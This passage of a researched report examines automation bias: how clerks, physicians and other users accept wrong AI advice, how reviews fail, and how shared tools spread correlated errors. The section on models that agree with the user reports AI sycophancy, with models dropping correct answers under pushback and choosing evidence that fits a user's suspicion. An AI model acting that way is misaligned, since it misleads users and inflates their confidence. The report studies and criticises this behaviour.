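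The experiment also varied how much work it took to disagree. Some participants only had to mark a suggestion as wrong, while others also had to enter the correct value. Those who had to enter a value accepted more wrong suggestions but wrongly rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared in a regression that controlled for other factors. A benefits office that made clerks write a justification for every override could expect fewer overrides, both correct and mistaken.

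Attitudes to AI made a clearer difference. Participants who had expressed favourable views of AI in a survey a week earlier missed more of its errors, and sceptics were more accurate. Scepticism helped in this experiment because more than half of the suggestions were wrong. With the benefits tool, which is right 95% of the time, sceptics might do worse than enthusiasts.

### Rejecting good advice

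Experiments that count only accepted errors miss the cases in which people reject correct advice. Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses (2026) counted both kinds of mistake in *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*. Each of the 59 nurses and 9 physicians in the study saw 21 fictional cases, 11 of which had deliberately wrong recommendations. The participants accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the correct ones.

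The analysis treated 50 missing responses as rejections. Depending on where those fell, the true acceptance rate for wrong advice could have been as high as 54%, or the true rejection rate for correct advice as low as 10%. Participants learned after every case whether the AI had been right, so by the end they could have worked out that it was wrong about half the time. They reported less trust in the wrong recommendations than in the correct ones, but still accepted half of the wrong ones. Without participants' own diagnoses for comparison, one can't tell how many acceptances were deference and how many were agreement, particularly as most participants were nurses, who don't ordinarily make these diagnoses.

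Kahn and colleagues report a far higher rate of algorithm aversion, with both cadets and the public rejecting correct advice in about 45% of trials. That figure is doubtful because they defined following advice as switching to it. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, received correct advice and kept her answer could therefore count as having rejected the advice.

Kahn and colleagues describe the count as covering only recommendations that contradicted the first answer. But it includes 516 cadet trials, close to the roughly 524 expected if it covered every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4 of the 9 conditions). If about half of the 516 recommendations were correct, the 229 recorded rejections would mean that cadets turned down almost nine in ten correct recommendations. More probably, most of these cadets already had the right answer and had nothing to change.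 Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the system from confidence in one's first answer.

There is better evidence that people sometimes underuse good advice. In a randomised trial led by Ethan Goh of Stanford University, which Sánchez reviews, 50 physicians diagnosed complex written cases with or without access to GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, but GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If physicians had recognised when the model was right, they should have gained far more than two points. The trial did not measure whether they gained so little because of algorithm aversion, which would mean they dismissed the model's suggestions, or because they asked it the wrong questions or settled too early on their own ideas.

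People might also reject advice because they have seen the tool fail. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 finding by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey that people avoid algorithms after seeing them err, even when the algorithms outperform humans overall. To look for a similar reaction, Beck and colleagues made the first three suggestions either all correct or all incorrect, but this had no meaningful effect on how participants judged the next seven. Perhaps participants did not need a general opinion of the AI because they had to compare each figure with a table anyway.

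### When changing one's mind helps

Willingness to follow advice can improve accuracy. In *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 American physicians watched a video of a patient with chest pain, played by either a white man or a Black woman. They answered four multiple-choice questions and could revise each answer after seeing or requesting advice from GPT-4. Their accuracy rose from 47% to 65% for the male patient and from 63% to 80% for the female patient.

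Much of the gain came from the first question. Only 12% of the physicians initially chose the correct response, which was to give a full dose of aspirin and refer the patient to the emergency department. Another 62% chose a low dose and a stress test within two or three days.

The experiment by Goh and colleagues was not designed to test wrong advice. It used a single case and had no group that reconsidered its answers without GPT-4. The model received a written summary that mentioned a subtle abnormality in the patient's heart tracing, while the physicians had to spot the abnormality themselves. Goh and colleagues doubt that this difference explains the gain.

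Measures based on changed answers leave out the errors that better advice would have corrected. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same case again in May 2024, it sometimes recommended the stress test. That advice would have confirmed the mistake most of the physicians had already made. None of those cases would have counted as a negative consultation, because the first judgement was already wrong. The same is true of the 10 files on which the benefits clerk and the tool agree on a wrong stop.

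Goh and colleagues also cite earlier work on treatment decisions in which physicians did better with a language model than with conventional resources, though no better than the model alone. Such a result would encourage an organisation that asks only whether the tool improves on unaided staff, but it doesn't show how many of the remaining errors came from following the tool and how many from overruling it.

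### From experiments to daily work

Wrong advice was much more common in the experiments than an organisation would normally tolerate:

| Participants | Share of advice that was wrong | Own answer before advice? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 pathology experts | Substantial errors on about half the images | Yes, two weeks earlier | Own first answer |
| 27 radiologists | 30% | No | Correct advice |
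| 44 physicians | 50% in one group | Not required | Sound advice |
| 236 cadets and 702 members of the public | About 50% | Yes, moments earlier | Own first answer |
| 2,784 online workers | 57% | No | None without AI |
| 68 nurses and physicians | 52% | No | None without AI |

Researchers have a practical reason for including so many wrong suggestions. If only 5% had been wrong, each radiologist would have seen just two in 40. But frequent errors probably change how people behave. They may make participants more wary, in which case the experiments underestimate how readily people follow a tool that seldom fails. Participants also know that carelessness won't harm a patient, so some may make less effort than they would at work. It isn't clear which effect is larger, so rates in practice could be higher or lower than those in the laboratory.

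Tools in real use are not always much more accurate than the experimental ones. Sánchez considers the mammography experiment's error rate far higher than that of systems in clinical use, but his review also covers the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals adopted before anyone evaluated it independently. When researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, about 88% of its alerts were false alarms and it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases.

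Errors are harder to catch in written cases and simulations than at work because participants can't seek more information. A physician reading a vignette can't examine the patient again the next day, and a clerk in a simulation can't phone the claimant. However, people gradually check a mostly reliable tool less over months of use, so participants in an experiment that lasts an hour or two may catch errors they would miss at work.

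Sánchez describes a field study in Poland that compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before and the three months after four centres introduced it into routine practice. The share in which doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors may have come to depend on the AI's prompts, but the comparison was not randomised and the mix of patients may have changed.

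The strongest field evidence, however, suggests that AI support does not make mammogram readers miss more cancers. In Sweden's MASAI trial, 105,934 women received either standard breast screening, with two readings of each mammogram, or screening in which AI supported the readers. Readers with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and their reading workload was 44% lower. If they had relied too heavily on the AI and missed cancers it failed to mark, one would expect more cancers to surface between screenings. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's criterion for being no worse.

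This does not necessarily contradict the eye-tracking study, in which readers with AI missed more of the cancers that the AI had missed. Like the students in Skitka's simulator, readers may miss more of what the tool fails to flag and still do better overall. The overall result matters most to a hospital deciding whether to adopt the system, but it does not show how many errors came from automation bias. A net gain in Swedish breast screening is also weak evidence about the effects of a tool that stops benefit payments.

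To measure automation bias in its own work, the benefits office would need to record a clerk's decision before she sees the tool's recommendation, then determine reliably which was correct. If it did this for 200 files, about 10 recommendations would be wrong at the tool's present error rate. That is too few to distinguish a clerk who follows 30% of bad advice from one who follows 60%.

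## How a tool multiplies the effects of poor judgement

When a clerk follows a wrong recommendation, a tool can increase the damage. It can present her error back to her in a more convincing form, make her more confident in it, let her repeat it on many more files, or lead clerks in other offices to make the same mistake.

### Mistakes in the question

People often phrase a question in a way that favours the answer they expect. Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, found that users' beliefs shaped their search terms, and that the narrow results then limited how far they changed their minds. For example, "caffeine health risks" is a narrow search and "caffeine health effects" is a broad one. Scientific American reports that between 9% and 34% of the search terms in the study were narrow, depending on the topic. Leung and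 Urminsky report that prompting people to correct for this themselves had little effect, but that people updated their beliefs more readily when a search engine or chatbot gave them broader results.

A benefits clerk who sees a £400 deposit and asks a chatbot why the claimant might be hiding income will get a list of reasons for hiding income. If she had asked what could explain the deposit, the list might have included a loan from the claimant's sister.

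The stated purpose of a question can also change the answer. Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, gave four AI models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5, six scenarios in which two things occurred together but the evidence did not show that one caused the other. When asked for academic scrutiny, the models withheld a causal judgement in 91.7% to 100% of responses, depending on the model. When asked for practical advice on the same findings, they withheld it in only 6.7% to 18.3%. For the practical prompts that asked for concrete recommendations or a rationale, they withheld it in one response in 200.

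A short follow-up asking the model to reconsider the judgement in terms of causal relationships restored the caution in 71.4% to 100% of cases. This takes little effort, but a manager has to suspect a problem before she would think to do it. All six scenarios concerned organisations adopting generative AI, so the exact rates may not hold for other subjects.

### Models that agree with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of an AI model to give answers that match a user's stated or implied beliefs, often at the expense of the truth. Developers train chatbots partly on human ratings, and Okumura cites research suggesting that people give higher ratings to answers that match their expectations. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, summarise two measurements of sycophancy. In one, models changed a correct answer to an incorrect one in 14.7%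 of cases after the user disagreed. In the other, when users stated a wrong belief, models agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average, with a range of 46.6% to 95.1%.

Batista and Griffiths also explain how an agreeable model can mislead a user who reasons perfectly well. Suppose a clerk thinks it equally likely that a deposit is undeclared wages or a loan. She tells a chatbot that she suspects wages, and it points out a detail of the case that one would expect in 80% of wage cases and 40% of loan cases. By Bayes' rule, she should update her odds as follows:

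new odds = old odds × (0.8 / 0.4)

Her odds that the deposit is wages rise from 1:1 to 2:1 after one such detail and to 8:1 after three, which makes her 89% sure. She is treating the details as a fair sample of the facts about the deposit, but the chatbot selected them because they fitted her suspicion. It would have selected details that fitted a loan if she had suggested one. Batista and Griffiths prove more generally that the average belief across many such users does not change, although each user becomes surer of the explanation she proposed.

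In one experiment, 557 people tried a version of a classic puzzle. They saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had three rounds to work out the rule, with further examples from a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers had to be even, but "increases by 2" is a natural first guess, and an example such as 8-10-12 appears to confirm it. Only 5.9% of participants who used an ordinary version of GPT-5.1 found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random sequences of even numbers. The ordinary model also raised people's confidence about as much as one instructed to be sycophantic.

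More people dropped out of the group with random sequences than out of any other, which may have inflated its success rate. But even if every dropout had failed to find the rule, the rate would still be about 25%. The main problem seems to have been that the examples depended on the participant's guess, rather than that the chatbot praised people. A chatbot instructed to make people feel intelligent did no worse than the ordinary one, with a success rate of 11.8%.

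### Choosing among good and bad advice

Users can also go wrong by choosing the wrong part of an answer. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, studied this with 640 owners of small businesses in Kenya, including farms, fast-food restaurants and internet cafés. They gave a randomly chosen half a WhatsApp assistant that ran on GPT-4 and usually answered a question with three to five suggestions. The other half received business guides, which people rarely use.

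Access to the assistant had no detectable effect on average revenues and profits, but owners whose businesses had been performing below the median did about 8% worse with it, while those above the median did about 15% better. The later journal version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, reports a loss of nearly 10% and a gain of over 15%. The evidence for the loss (p = 0.007 in the 2024 version) is stronger than for the gain (p = 0.07).

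Otis and colleagues found no sign that the stronger owners had asked better questions. Both groups sent similar numbers of messages on similar topics and received similar advice. The researchers also trained a program to tell from the messages which group an owner belonged to, and it did no better than guessing.

The groups differed in which suggestions they carried out. Among weaker owners, 39% of those without the assistant reported advertising or cutting prices, and those with it were 11.8 percentage points more likely to do so. Stronger owners more often described changes specific to their business, such as finding another source of power during blackouts or stocking a new car-wash detergent.

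Cutting prices is generic advice that can easily backfire. If a shop buys an item for 80 shillings and sells it for 100, a 10% discount means it must sell twice as many to make the same profit.

This explanation is less certain than the split, because Otis and colleagues looked for it after a surprising result and their estimate of the increase in discounts and advertising has a confidence interval of roughly 1 to 23 points. The explanation still fits the data better than the idea that poor questions produced poor answers. The assistant offered both groups helpful and harmful suggestions, and the weaker owners were worse at telling the two kinds apart.

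### Confidence and the willingness to say "I don't know"

In a benefits office, a clerk who admits that she doesn't know whether a claimant is entitled to benefits will call the claimant or pass the file to a colleague. If a tool gives her an answer, she may see no reason to do either.

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 participants. The researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let participants decline to answer. They chose questions that their AI model almost always got wrong, so that relying on it could not be a sensible way to save effort. In the first experiment, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the time, compared with 6% for those who could consult it. In a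 repeat of the experiment, the figures were 44% and 3%.

Two further experiments offered some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and paid nothing for declining, with a reminder beside every question. The first of these, with 843 participants, gave the following results. (The last column is whatever remains after the other two.)

| Condition | Declined | Right | Wrong |
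|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 32% | 28% | 40% |
| AI available, no payment | 2% | 11% | 87% |
| No AI, payment | 41% | 27% | 32% |
| AI available, payment | 8% | 16% | 76% |

Without payments, access to AI more than doubled the number of wrong answers. Some of these came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer, but the share of right answers also fell, so the AI must have led some people away from right answers they would otherwise have given. With payments, participants lost an average of half a cent per question without AI and six cents with access to it, although they could have avoided any loss by leaving every question blank.

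Paying participants for accuracy raised the share of questions they declined by a similar amount with and without AI, but the share started far lower when AI was available. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that payments would encourage caution less when AI was available. Advice affected participants even when they had not asked for it. When it appeared automatically and nobody was paid for accuracy, the share of declined questions fell from 35% to 1%.

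In an earlier experiment in the series, participants also rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Their ratings averaged 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. People presumably report little confidence when they decline to answer, but this explains only a small part of the gap. Participants without AI declined only 17% of the questions, so even if they reported zero confidence each time, their confidence in their other answers averaged about 36.

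The size of these effects probably depends on the unusual questions. If the AI had usually been right, answering instead of saying "I don't know" would often have been the correct decision. Marcoccia and colleagues did not test whether people also stop saying "I don't know" when the advice is mostly good. According to IBM Think, the paper had not yet gone through peer review when Capraro discussed it there.

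Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders (2025), in *Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions*, report a similar pattern among managers and executives. Nearly 300 of them forecast Nvidia's share price, then either talked to peers or consulted ChatGPT. Those who used ChatGPT became more optimistic and overconfident, and their forecasts got worse. Discussion with peers made forecasts more conservative and more accurate.

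The result on accuracy is weak evidence because it concerns a single share, and the optimists' forecasts would have been more accurate had Nvidia's price risen faster. The change in confidence doesn't depend on what the share did, but the advice itself may have contributed as much as the way executives used it. *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?* (Chen, Green and colleagues, 2025) found that language models extrapolate recent trends in share prices too far, and give forecasts that are too optimistic and ranges that are too narrow. An executive who copied such a forecast would have become overconfident too.

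### Volume

A tool can reduce an office's error rate and still increase its number of errors. Suppose that the benefits office used to decide 200 cases a month without a tool and got 10% of them wrong. With the tool it decides 1,000, and 5% of the recommendations are wrong. The clerks check in a hurry and let 90% of the wrong recommendations through:

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
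| Cases decided | 200 | 1,000 |
| Wrong decisions | 20 | 45 |
| Right decisions | 180 | 955 |
| Error rate | 10% | 4.5% |

The office makes 25 more wrong decisions a month and 775 more right ones. If a wrong decision costs £600, the extra errors cost £15,000 a month, so the change is worthwhile if the extra right decisions are worth more than about £19 each.

Whether claimants are better off with the tool depends on what would have happened to the other 800 cases without it. If they were new claims, 800 people would have kept waiting for money, and most of them are better off with the tool. If they were existing payments that nobody would otherwise have reviewed, each extra payment wrongly stopped harms a claimant whom the office would have left alone. The office gets the savings from the payments it was right to stop.

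Errors rise because the office decides five times as many cases without a similar increase in careful checking. If all 1,000 cases received the £10 check, 10 errors would remain, half as many as before the office had the tool. With hurried checks, the office could decide only about 440 cases before exceeding its old total of 20 errors.

The capacity to correct mistakes can also fall behind. If the appeals team can handle 20 wrong decisions a month, it was able to keep up before. With 45 arriving each month, it would have a backlog of 300 after a year if everybody appealed.

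Recruitment already works at this sort of volume. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4.2 million job applications that pymetrics, a company selling recruitment software, had scored for 156 employers. Each position attracted an average of 2,404 applications, too many for people to review by hand. On average, the software did not recommend 41.8% of applications, or about 1,000 for a typical position, and a hiring manager was unlikely to consider these further. The study does not show how many of those 1,000 were good candidates.

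### Shared tools and correlated errors

A tool's mistakes can also repeat across organisations that use it. When many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms, researchers call this an algorithmic monoculture, by analogy with farming a single crop. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) traces the formal argument to a 2021 paper by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave everyone worse off overall than independent, less consistent judgements would.

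When employers share a hiring tool, more good candidates can end up with no offer, even if the tool makes fewer mistakes than the employers did. Suppose 1,000 good candidates each apply to three employers, and each employer wrongly rejects 20% of them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, the chance that all three reject the same person is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so about eight good candidates get no offer. Now suppose all three buy the same software, which wrongly rejects only 10%. Each employer makes half as many mistakes and is satisfied with the software. But the software rejects the same 100 people at all three employers, so 100 good candidates get no offer.

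Bommasani and colleagues looked for this pattern in the pymetrics data, in which some models screened applicants for more than one company. Of the applicants who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, which is more than expected by chance. Applicants would need to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

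Some of this overlap may be legitimate, because ten competent interviewers would also tend to reject the same unsuitable candidate. Bommasani and colleagues did not measure whether the scores predicted success at work, so they can't separate correlated errors from correlated good judgement. They did find that at least one pymetrics model would have recommended each applicant if they had applied for every position, so nobody was unsuitable for every position by the software's own standard.

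They also compared their results with an earlier study in which researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 large American companies. The rejections in that study were distributed almost exactly as they would be if each company had decided independently. However, researchers in such studies deliberately invent similar applicants, so one would expect the companies' rejections to overlap less than they would for real people, who differ in ability.

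Organisations may repeat each other's errors even if they buy from different suppliers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models tend to make the same mistakes, and *Monocultural Biases* (2026) cites an experiment in which several language models all rejected some of the same job applicants. The same problem arises within one organisation when a clerk and her supervisor rely on the same output.

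Not everyone considers monoculture a serious danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026), the philosopher Brian Hedden and Raghavan, who helped to formulate the original argument, doubt that monoculture raises the risk of people being excluded everywhere. They take more seriously the objection that a single algorithm uses less information than several different ones, but don't find it decisive against monoculture in general. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates the greatest possible loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare there.

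These more reassuring results may not apply to benefits. When an employer wrongly rejects a candidate, somebody else usually gets the job, so the total loss can be small even if the rejected person suffers badly. But if a benefits office wrongly stops a payment, no other claimant receives it. If the offices that pay a claimant's housing and income support use the same tool, she can also lose both in the same month, when she needs one to make up for the loss of the other.

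### When weaker users gain most

Several experiments have found the opposite of the Kenyan result. Otis and colleagues review earlier trials of generative AI in work such as customer support and business writing, including those by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond and by Noy and Zhang. In these trials, AI improved average performance, and the least productive workers usually gained the most. On that evidence, a tool makes up for poor judgement instead of multiplying its effects.

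The type of task explains much of the difference. A customer-support worker who is given a good draft can send it, even if the worker could not have written it. *How People Create and Destroy Value with Gen AI* describes an experiment by the consulting firm BCG. About 90% of participants did better on a creative task with GPT-4, and people did best when they did not try to edit its output. On a business problem outside the model's competence, many accepted misleading output, and participants using GPT-4 performed 23% worse than people without it.

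Accepting a tool's recommendations without checking them also narrows the gap between strong and weak users. Suppose one clerk in the benefits office would get 100 files in 1,000 wrong on her own and another would get 20 wrong. If both accept every recommendation from a tool that is wrong on 50, the first makes 50 fewer mistakes and the second makes 30 more. If the tool were wrong on 150, the first would make 50 more mistakes than on her own and the second 130 more.

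The Kenyan owners received about two dozen suggestions on average and had to choose which to carry out, so the pattern can't come from everybody following all the advice. Their own judgement still affected the result. Holtz, one of the researchers, told Columbia Business School that people need expertise to get the most from AI advice, and that there is some evidence human coaches can help supply it.

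Weaker users can therefore expect to gain most when a task is narrow, the tool is usually right and they can use its output unchanged. They are more likely to fall behind when they have to pick out the useful parts of mixed advice. Both can happen in the same job. The benefits tool would help an inexperienced clerk with most of her files, but she would probably do worse than an experienced colleague on the 50 where it is wrong, as the less experienced radiologists did in the mammography experiment.

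## How errors pass through review inside an organisation

A clerk in the benefits office who accepts a recommendation usually writes a line in the case record, such as "undeclared earnings, stop from 1 May", and sends the file to her supervisor. The supervisor approves it together with 40 others, and the payments team stops the payment. Nobody has learned anything new about the claimant since the tool produced its recommendation, but the record now shows a decision with two names on it. The clerk may have checked less carefully because she expected her supervisor to catch mistakes, and the supervisor may have assumed that the clerk had already checked.

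### What extra reviewers add

Suppose the office sends every recommendation past three reviewers, each of whom misses 20% of the wrong ones. If they work independently, the number of wrong recommendations that get past all three each month is:

50 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.4

That is about five a year. But if all three reviewers read the same summary, and their mistakes come from what it leaves out, they miss the same 10 files. All 10 get through because the second and third reviewers catch nothing that the first one missed.

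Even independent reviewers become expensive quickly, because each one has fewer errors left to find. If every review costs £10 and reviewers pass on only the files they approve, the costs are as follows:

| Reviewer | Files reviewed | Cost | Errors caught if independent | Cost per error caught | Errors caught if all read the same summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1,000 | £10,000 | 40 | £250 | 40 |
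| Second | 960 | £9,600 | 8 | £1,200 | 0 |
| Third | 952 | £9,520 | 1.6 | £5,950 | 0 |

Most offices are probably somewhere between the two cases. Suppose the summary omits the decisive fact in eight of the 50 wrong files, and each reviewer also misses two of the other 42 through ordinary inattention. One reviewer lets 10 errors through, two let through about 8.1, and three let through just over eight. Adding more reviewers will not bring the number below eight unless one of them looks at something other than the summary.

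The calculation also assumes that people work as carefully in a group of three as they would alone. If each reviewer relaxes because two others will look at the file, and misses 60% of errors, then 10.8 of the 50 errors get through (50 × 0.6³), slightly more than one careful reviewer would have missed.

### Two-person crews

Skitka's experiment with 144 students compared different instructions about checking the aid and also tested whether a second person would catch the errors. Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot watched the same display and also had 75 multiplication problems to solve, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties. The researchers told both that they were responsible for monitoring.

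In a study published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 2000, two-person crews missed, on average, 1.85 of the six events that a decision aid failed to announce and followed 3.25 of its six wrong instructions. Having a second person made no significant difference to either number.

If a student working alone misses about 31% of the unannounced events (1.85 / 6), two students watching independently would both miss about 10%, or 0.6 of the six. An experiment with 48 crews of each size should have detected an improvement that large, but it could easily have failed to detect a benefit of half an error per crew.

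One possible reason is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort in a group. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people watching for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as alone. The co-pilots also had sums to do, and they saw the same misleading messages as the pilots. A supervisor who has her own caseload and reads the clerk's summary is in much the same position.

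The participants were students. Only the pilot pressed the buttons, so the error count doesn't show whether co-pilots missed a problem or noticed it and failed to persuade the pilot. A parallel simulation at NASA found that automation bias persisted among professional pilots in two-person crews, but it had no solo pilots for comparison.

### What people are accountable for

Holding people accountable for their work can reduce automation bias, depending on what they are accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that students held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors. Students held accountable for other parts of the task, such as responding quickly, did not show the same improvement.

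The result was less clear with professional pilots. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they were accountable had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more often and make fewer errors, but the researchers made that comparison only after the experiment. Conscientiousness may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to check their instruments, in which case a manager could not produce the same behaviour by telling staff they are accountable. Perhaps pilots already feel so responsible for the flight that an experimenter's instruction adds little.

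*Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance* reports an experiment in which 52 students identified targets in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students the researchers held accountable.

A benefits office that counts closed files holds its clerks accountable for speed, whatever its policy on accuracy. It can hold them accountable for accuracy only if it knows which decisions were wrong, and an office that relies on appeals to find errors learns of only five of the 50 wrong decisions.

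### Civil servants and selective adherence

In *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc report three experiments in the Netherlands on how people use advice in public administration. In the first, 605 participants saw a prediction of teachers' performance that contradicted other evidence about the teachers. Some learned that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Those who learned it came from an algorithm were no more inclined to follow it than the others, so Alon-Barkat and Busuioc found no evidence of automation bias.

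This test is stricter than most, because the difference would have been zero even if participants had followed every misleading prediction from both sources. The result therefore fits the experiments in which cadets and physicians followed wrong advice from people and from AI about equally often.

The second experiment, with 904 participants, also tested selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it agrees with a stereotype. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the advice came from a human or an algorithm.

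Only the third experiment used civil servants, and it found neither automation bias nor selective adherence among the 1,345 who took part. It took place shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but they could not compare these civil servants with others who had never heard of the scandal. Civil servants may also differ from other people in ways unrelated to the scandal.

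If reviewers adhere selectively, an office can't see it in the overall catch rate. Suppose 25 of the 50 wrongly stopped claimants belong to a minority, and reviewers catch 70% of the errors against them and 90% of the errors against everyone else. The catch rate is still 80% and 10 errors get through, but 7.5 of them harm minority claimants and 2.5 harm the others.

### Time, overrides, rank and lost origins

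If a proper check takes 20 minutes, checking 1,000 files takes 333 hours. A full-time clerk has perhaps 140 hours a month, so one clerk working alone can check 420 files and has to approve the other 580 unread. Those 580 contain 29 wrong recommendations on average, and she will miss about four more among the files she checks. About 33 wrong recommendations therefore go through that month, even though she works carefully.

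*Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, cites research on officials who "rubber stamp" a computer's proposal because they lack the time, context or skills to judge it. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) argues that time pressure and productivity targets turn scrutiny into routine acceptance. In his own research, systems that gave direct answers led people to rely on them more over time, and those people then had trouble detecting even obvious errors. Giving a clerk more time after a year of hurried approvals may therefore not restore her earlier ability to catch errors.

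Many offices require a written reason for overriding the tool and none for accepting it. This makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, though the rule can seem prudent because the tool is usually right and an unexplained override could hide favouritism. In the emissions experiment by Beck and colleagues, participants who had to do extra work to disagree accepted more wrong suggestions. The rule also makes it easier to blame a clerk for a wrong override, because her written reason is on file, than for accepting a wrong recommendation, when she can point to the tool. Zuiderveen Borgesius notes that people may follow a computer's advice partly to limit their own responsibility.

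Having to justify a decision doesn't necessarily improve it. *Do the Right Thing* describes an experiment in which managers predicted how much consumers would like 12 advertisements, and some of the managers expected to have to justify their predictions. It warns that accountability can produce "policy bolstering", where managers from different parts of a company each favour their own department's way of deciding. A clerk who has to satisfy a fraud manager may learn to write reasons the manager likes, such as a missing document, even if her real doubt is about the claimant's illness.

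Rank also makes errors harder to challenge. If the head of the office chose the tool and told everyone it was 95% accurate, a clerk who often overrides it may seem to be criticising the head of the office. An auditor who finds a mistake after the supervisor has signed has to contradict the supervisor as well as the tool. Deferring to a senior colleague makes sense when the colleague knows more, but here the clerk who read the payslip knows more than the supervisor who approved 40 files together. Spatola includes "hierarchical validation" among the conditions that make it rational for officials to rely on automation. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings argues that people can come to treat the interface as a legitimate authority, and that it can act as a "moral buffer", distancing them from the consequences of a decision.

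The origin of a recommendation can also be lost as staff pass it on. Suppose the tool's output is "possible match with an earnings record under the same name, different address". The clerk writes "undeclared earnings", the supervisor approves it, and the housing office copies the entry into its own file. A later reviewer finds the same entry in two departments' records and reasonably takes each as confirming the other.

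Counting the same evidence twice can make a case look stronger than it is. Suppose a reviewer starts with even odds that a claimant has undeclared earnings, and a certain kind of record is four times as likely to appear when the claimant has such earnings as when the claimant does not. Two independent records would raise the odds to 16:1, a probability of 94%. If both records came from the same data match, the odds should be only 4:1, or 80%, but neither file would show that they shared a source.

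### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") to compare the treatment on a bill with the patient's diagnosis. In 2023, Rucker, Miller and Armstrong reported for the news organisation ProPublica that Cigna's doctors used it to reject claims in bulk without reading them. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, ProPublica cited documents showing that doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor reportedly denied as many as 60,000 in a month.

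At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, the equivalent of about 78 doctors working full-time for the two months. The average is so low that the doctors can't have studied most of the patients' records. The average doesn't measure how many denials were wrong, since a bill with the wrong diagnosis code might deserve rejection without further reading.

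Cigna disputed the report, calling it "biased and incomplete". It told ProPublica that it had created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings, and that claims with correct diagnosis codes were approved automatically. Rucker and colleagues report that the company also called it "incorrect" to say that PxDx let doctors reject claims without examining them. In court, Cigna said the lawsuits that followed rested on a fundamental misunderstanding of how the process works and when the company uses it. The trade publication RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* objected that the patient's case at the centre of the report did not prove wrongdoing, but expressed little doubt that Cigna and other insurers deny some claims they should pay.

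Patients who sued Cigna in California in 2023 allege in their *Third Amended Complaint* (2024) that the company automatically denied claims without the individual physician review it had guaranteed. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the legal question is whether an algorithm can provide the individual review that California law requires or whether a human must.

Cigna argued that it had complied with its health plans because its doctors were the ones using the algorithm. Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025) reports that Judge Dale Drozd rejected that argument at the end of March 2025. The plans required a medical director to decide whether treatment was necessary, and in the judge's view that did not permit an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button".

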